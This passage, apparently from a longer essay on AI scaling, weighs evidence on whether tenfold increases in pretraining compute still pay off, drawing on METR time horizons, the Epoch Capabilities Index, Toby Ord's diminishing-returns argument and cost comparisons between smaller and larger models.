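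The gap is just as wide in projections. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Forethought gives, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Over 20 months, the slower rate would multiply horizons by nine and the faster one by about 110, while the loss drop alone would multiply them by 1.5. Neither of two known measurement problems is large enough to close this gap. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

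A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers a wider range of tests. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks by fitting a sigmoid to each one:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these values together from the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models' scores link those tests. A model gets a high index by doing well on benchmarks where most other models do poorly. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so differences between models' indexes are meaningful but percentages aren't.

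On this index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. There is no fixed conversion between nats and index points, so the reference step can't be expressed in points.

Together with OpenAI's loss graph, these measurements are strong evidence that abilities can grow rapidly without much of a drop in pretraining loss. The index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's loss hardly changed apart from GPT-4.5. It rose by another 17 points in the following 13 months, when the loss fell substantially. The index's pace changed much less sharply than the loss did, though the tokenizer problem makes this comparison uncertain.

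As the base models changed, developers also trained models to reason, gave them tools and let them write far more text before answering. Much of this work focused on programming, which most of METR's tasks also involve. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord adds that METR's horizons could keep rising simply because developers spend more on each attempt, since the measure doesn't penalise cost. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the total growth in horizons by the total drop in loss and use the result to forecast the next run.

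The loss drop may also have contributed more than a factor of 1.2 or 1.8. The errors that end long tasks may fall faster than the average reducible loss, and some of the gains from post-training may have depended on a better base model. The measurements can't separate these effects, because nobody ran the same post-training on base models with different losses and published the horizons.

### The case for modest returns

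Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, that steady progress has hidden how inefficient scaling is. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. On the 2020 compute curve, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes a million times more compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows faster than the third power. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, but the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had managed one halving of the error and that a third would probably be out of reach.

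The million-fold figure makes the picture look worse than it has to because it is for the total loss, most of which no model can remove. Under the refitted law, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times more compute. That is still a large increase, and Ord's broader point holds for either measure. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute budget again, which can't continue forever.

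In the 2026 discussion, Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws will hold. He claims that adding chips to pretraining is becoming less effective as a way to get more useful models, and that the same will soon happen to reinforcement learning and to longer thinking at the time of use. He finds that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, and he expects the supply of good text to run short. He thinks scaling will matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027, though he allows that a new method of scaling could prevent this.

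Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thought that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning took the lead, according to a summary of an interview with him in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

Running costs strengthen the case. In the reference step, the best model grows 3.3 times larger, and each of its tokens costs roughly 3.3 times as much. For slightly less than the cost of one answer from the larger model, a user could get three from the smaller one. The table compares these two options, assuming independent attempts, a perfect checker that picks out any right answer, and a −ln p that is a third lower for the larger model.

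| Smaller model's chance in one attempt | Three attempts with the smaller model | One attempt with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 22% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.22% |

With a perfect checker, the smaller model is the better buy for any task it can do more than about 4 per cent of the time. This is one possible explanation for GPT-4.5's reception, because most people judged it on tasks that cheaper models could already do. The larger model is better for very hard problems. It is also better when answers are difficult to check, because three unchecked answers are little more useful than one.

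### The case for larger returns

In the Forethought article, Ord grants that real-world effects may scale much better than loss does. Even a very inefficient route to an AI system that could do a large share of human work would be worth the money. He thinks this is why people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei found the scaling laws so exciting. They saw room to increase spending thousands of times over before it stopped making sense.

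OpenAI has claimed that this is already happening, citing two graphs that show its compute and revenue both tripling every year. Ord replied in the discussion thread that the graphs would imply an exponent of about 1 between compute and revenue, compared with 0.05 between compute and loss. He found it unlikely that something as messy as revenue would follow compute so exactly, and thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. The graphs are therefore weak evidence that the next tenfold step will pay for itself.

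The better argument is that pretraining improves everything built on top of it. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model can't learn to reason from scratch and needs knowledge to reason with. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the GPT-4.5 team thought better pretraining raises ability broadly, while reasoning training tends to help in narrower areas. Ord similarly says that reinforcement learning works where a program can verify the answer and where developers care enough to build the training problems. He suspects that benchmarks therefore overstate progress elsewhere.

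tmychow turns this into an argument about cost. A developer who wants a model to be good at everything would have to pay for reinforcement learning in a very large number of fields, and training in one field can damage another. A developer pays for pretraining once, and it helps in all of them. Customers also pay for every token that a reasoning model writes before it answers. If a model costs 3.3 times more per token but needs less than 30 per cent as many tokens to reach the same answer, it is cheaper to use. Nobody has published figures that show whether a tenfold step in pretraining saves that much, but the argument explains why a developer might return to larger base models even if their test scores rise only modestly.

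A developer can also get most of the loss drop without spending all the new compute on pretraining. Ord suggests that a sensible balance might be 3 parts pretraining to 1 part reinforcement learning and 2 parts inference, which would give reinforcement learning a quarter of the training compute. With that split in the larger run, pretraining compute would grow by a factor of 7.5 instead of 10, and the loss would fall by 0.014 nats instead of 0.016. Reinforcement learning would get more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over twice the compute of the entire smaller run.

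The size of the combined effect depends on whether the gains add or multiply. Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning methods are worth ten times more pretraining is compatible with addition, in which post-training gives every base model the same boost. For the gains to multiply, the boost would have to grow as the base model improves. Shen and colleagues found this in chess, where models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but their largest models had only about a billion parameters.

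OpenAI's 2026 models can't settle the question, because their pretraining and post-training improved at the same time. A direct test would apply identical post-training to two frontier base models whose pretraining compute differs tenfold. OpenAI could have run this test with GPT-4.5 and a smaller model, but if it did, it hasn't published the result.
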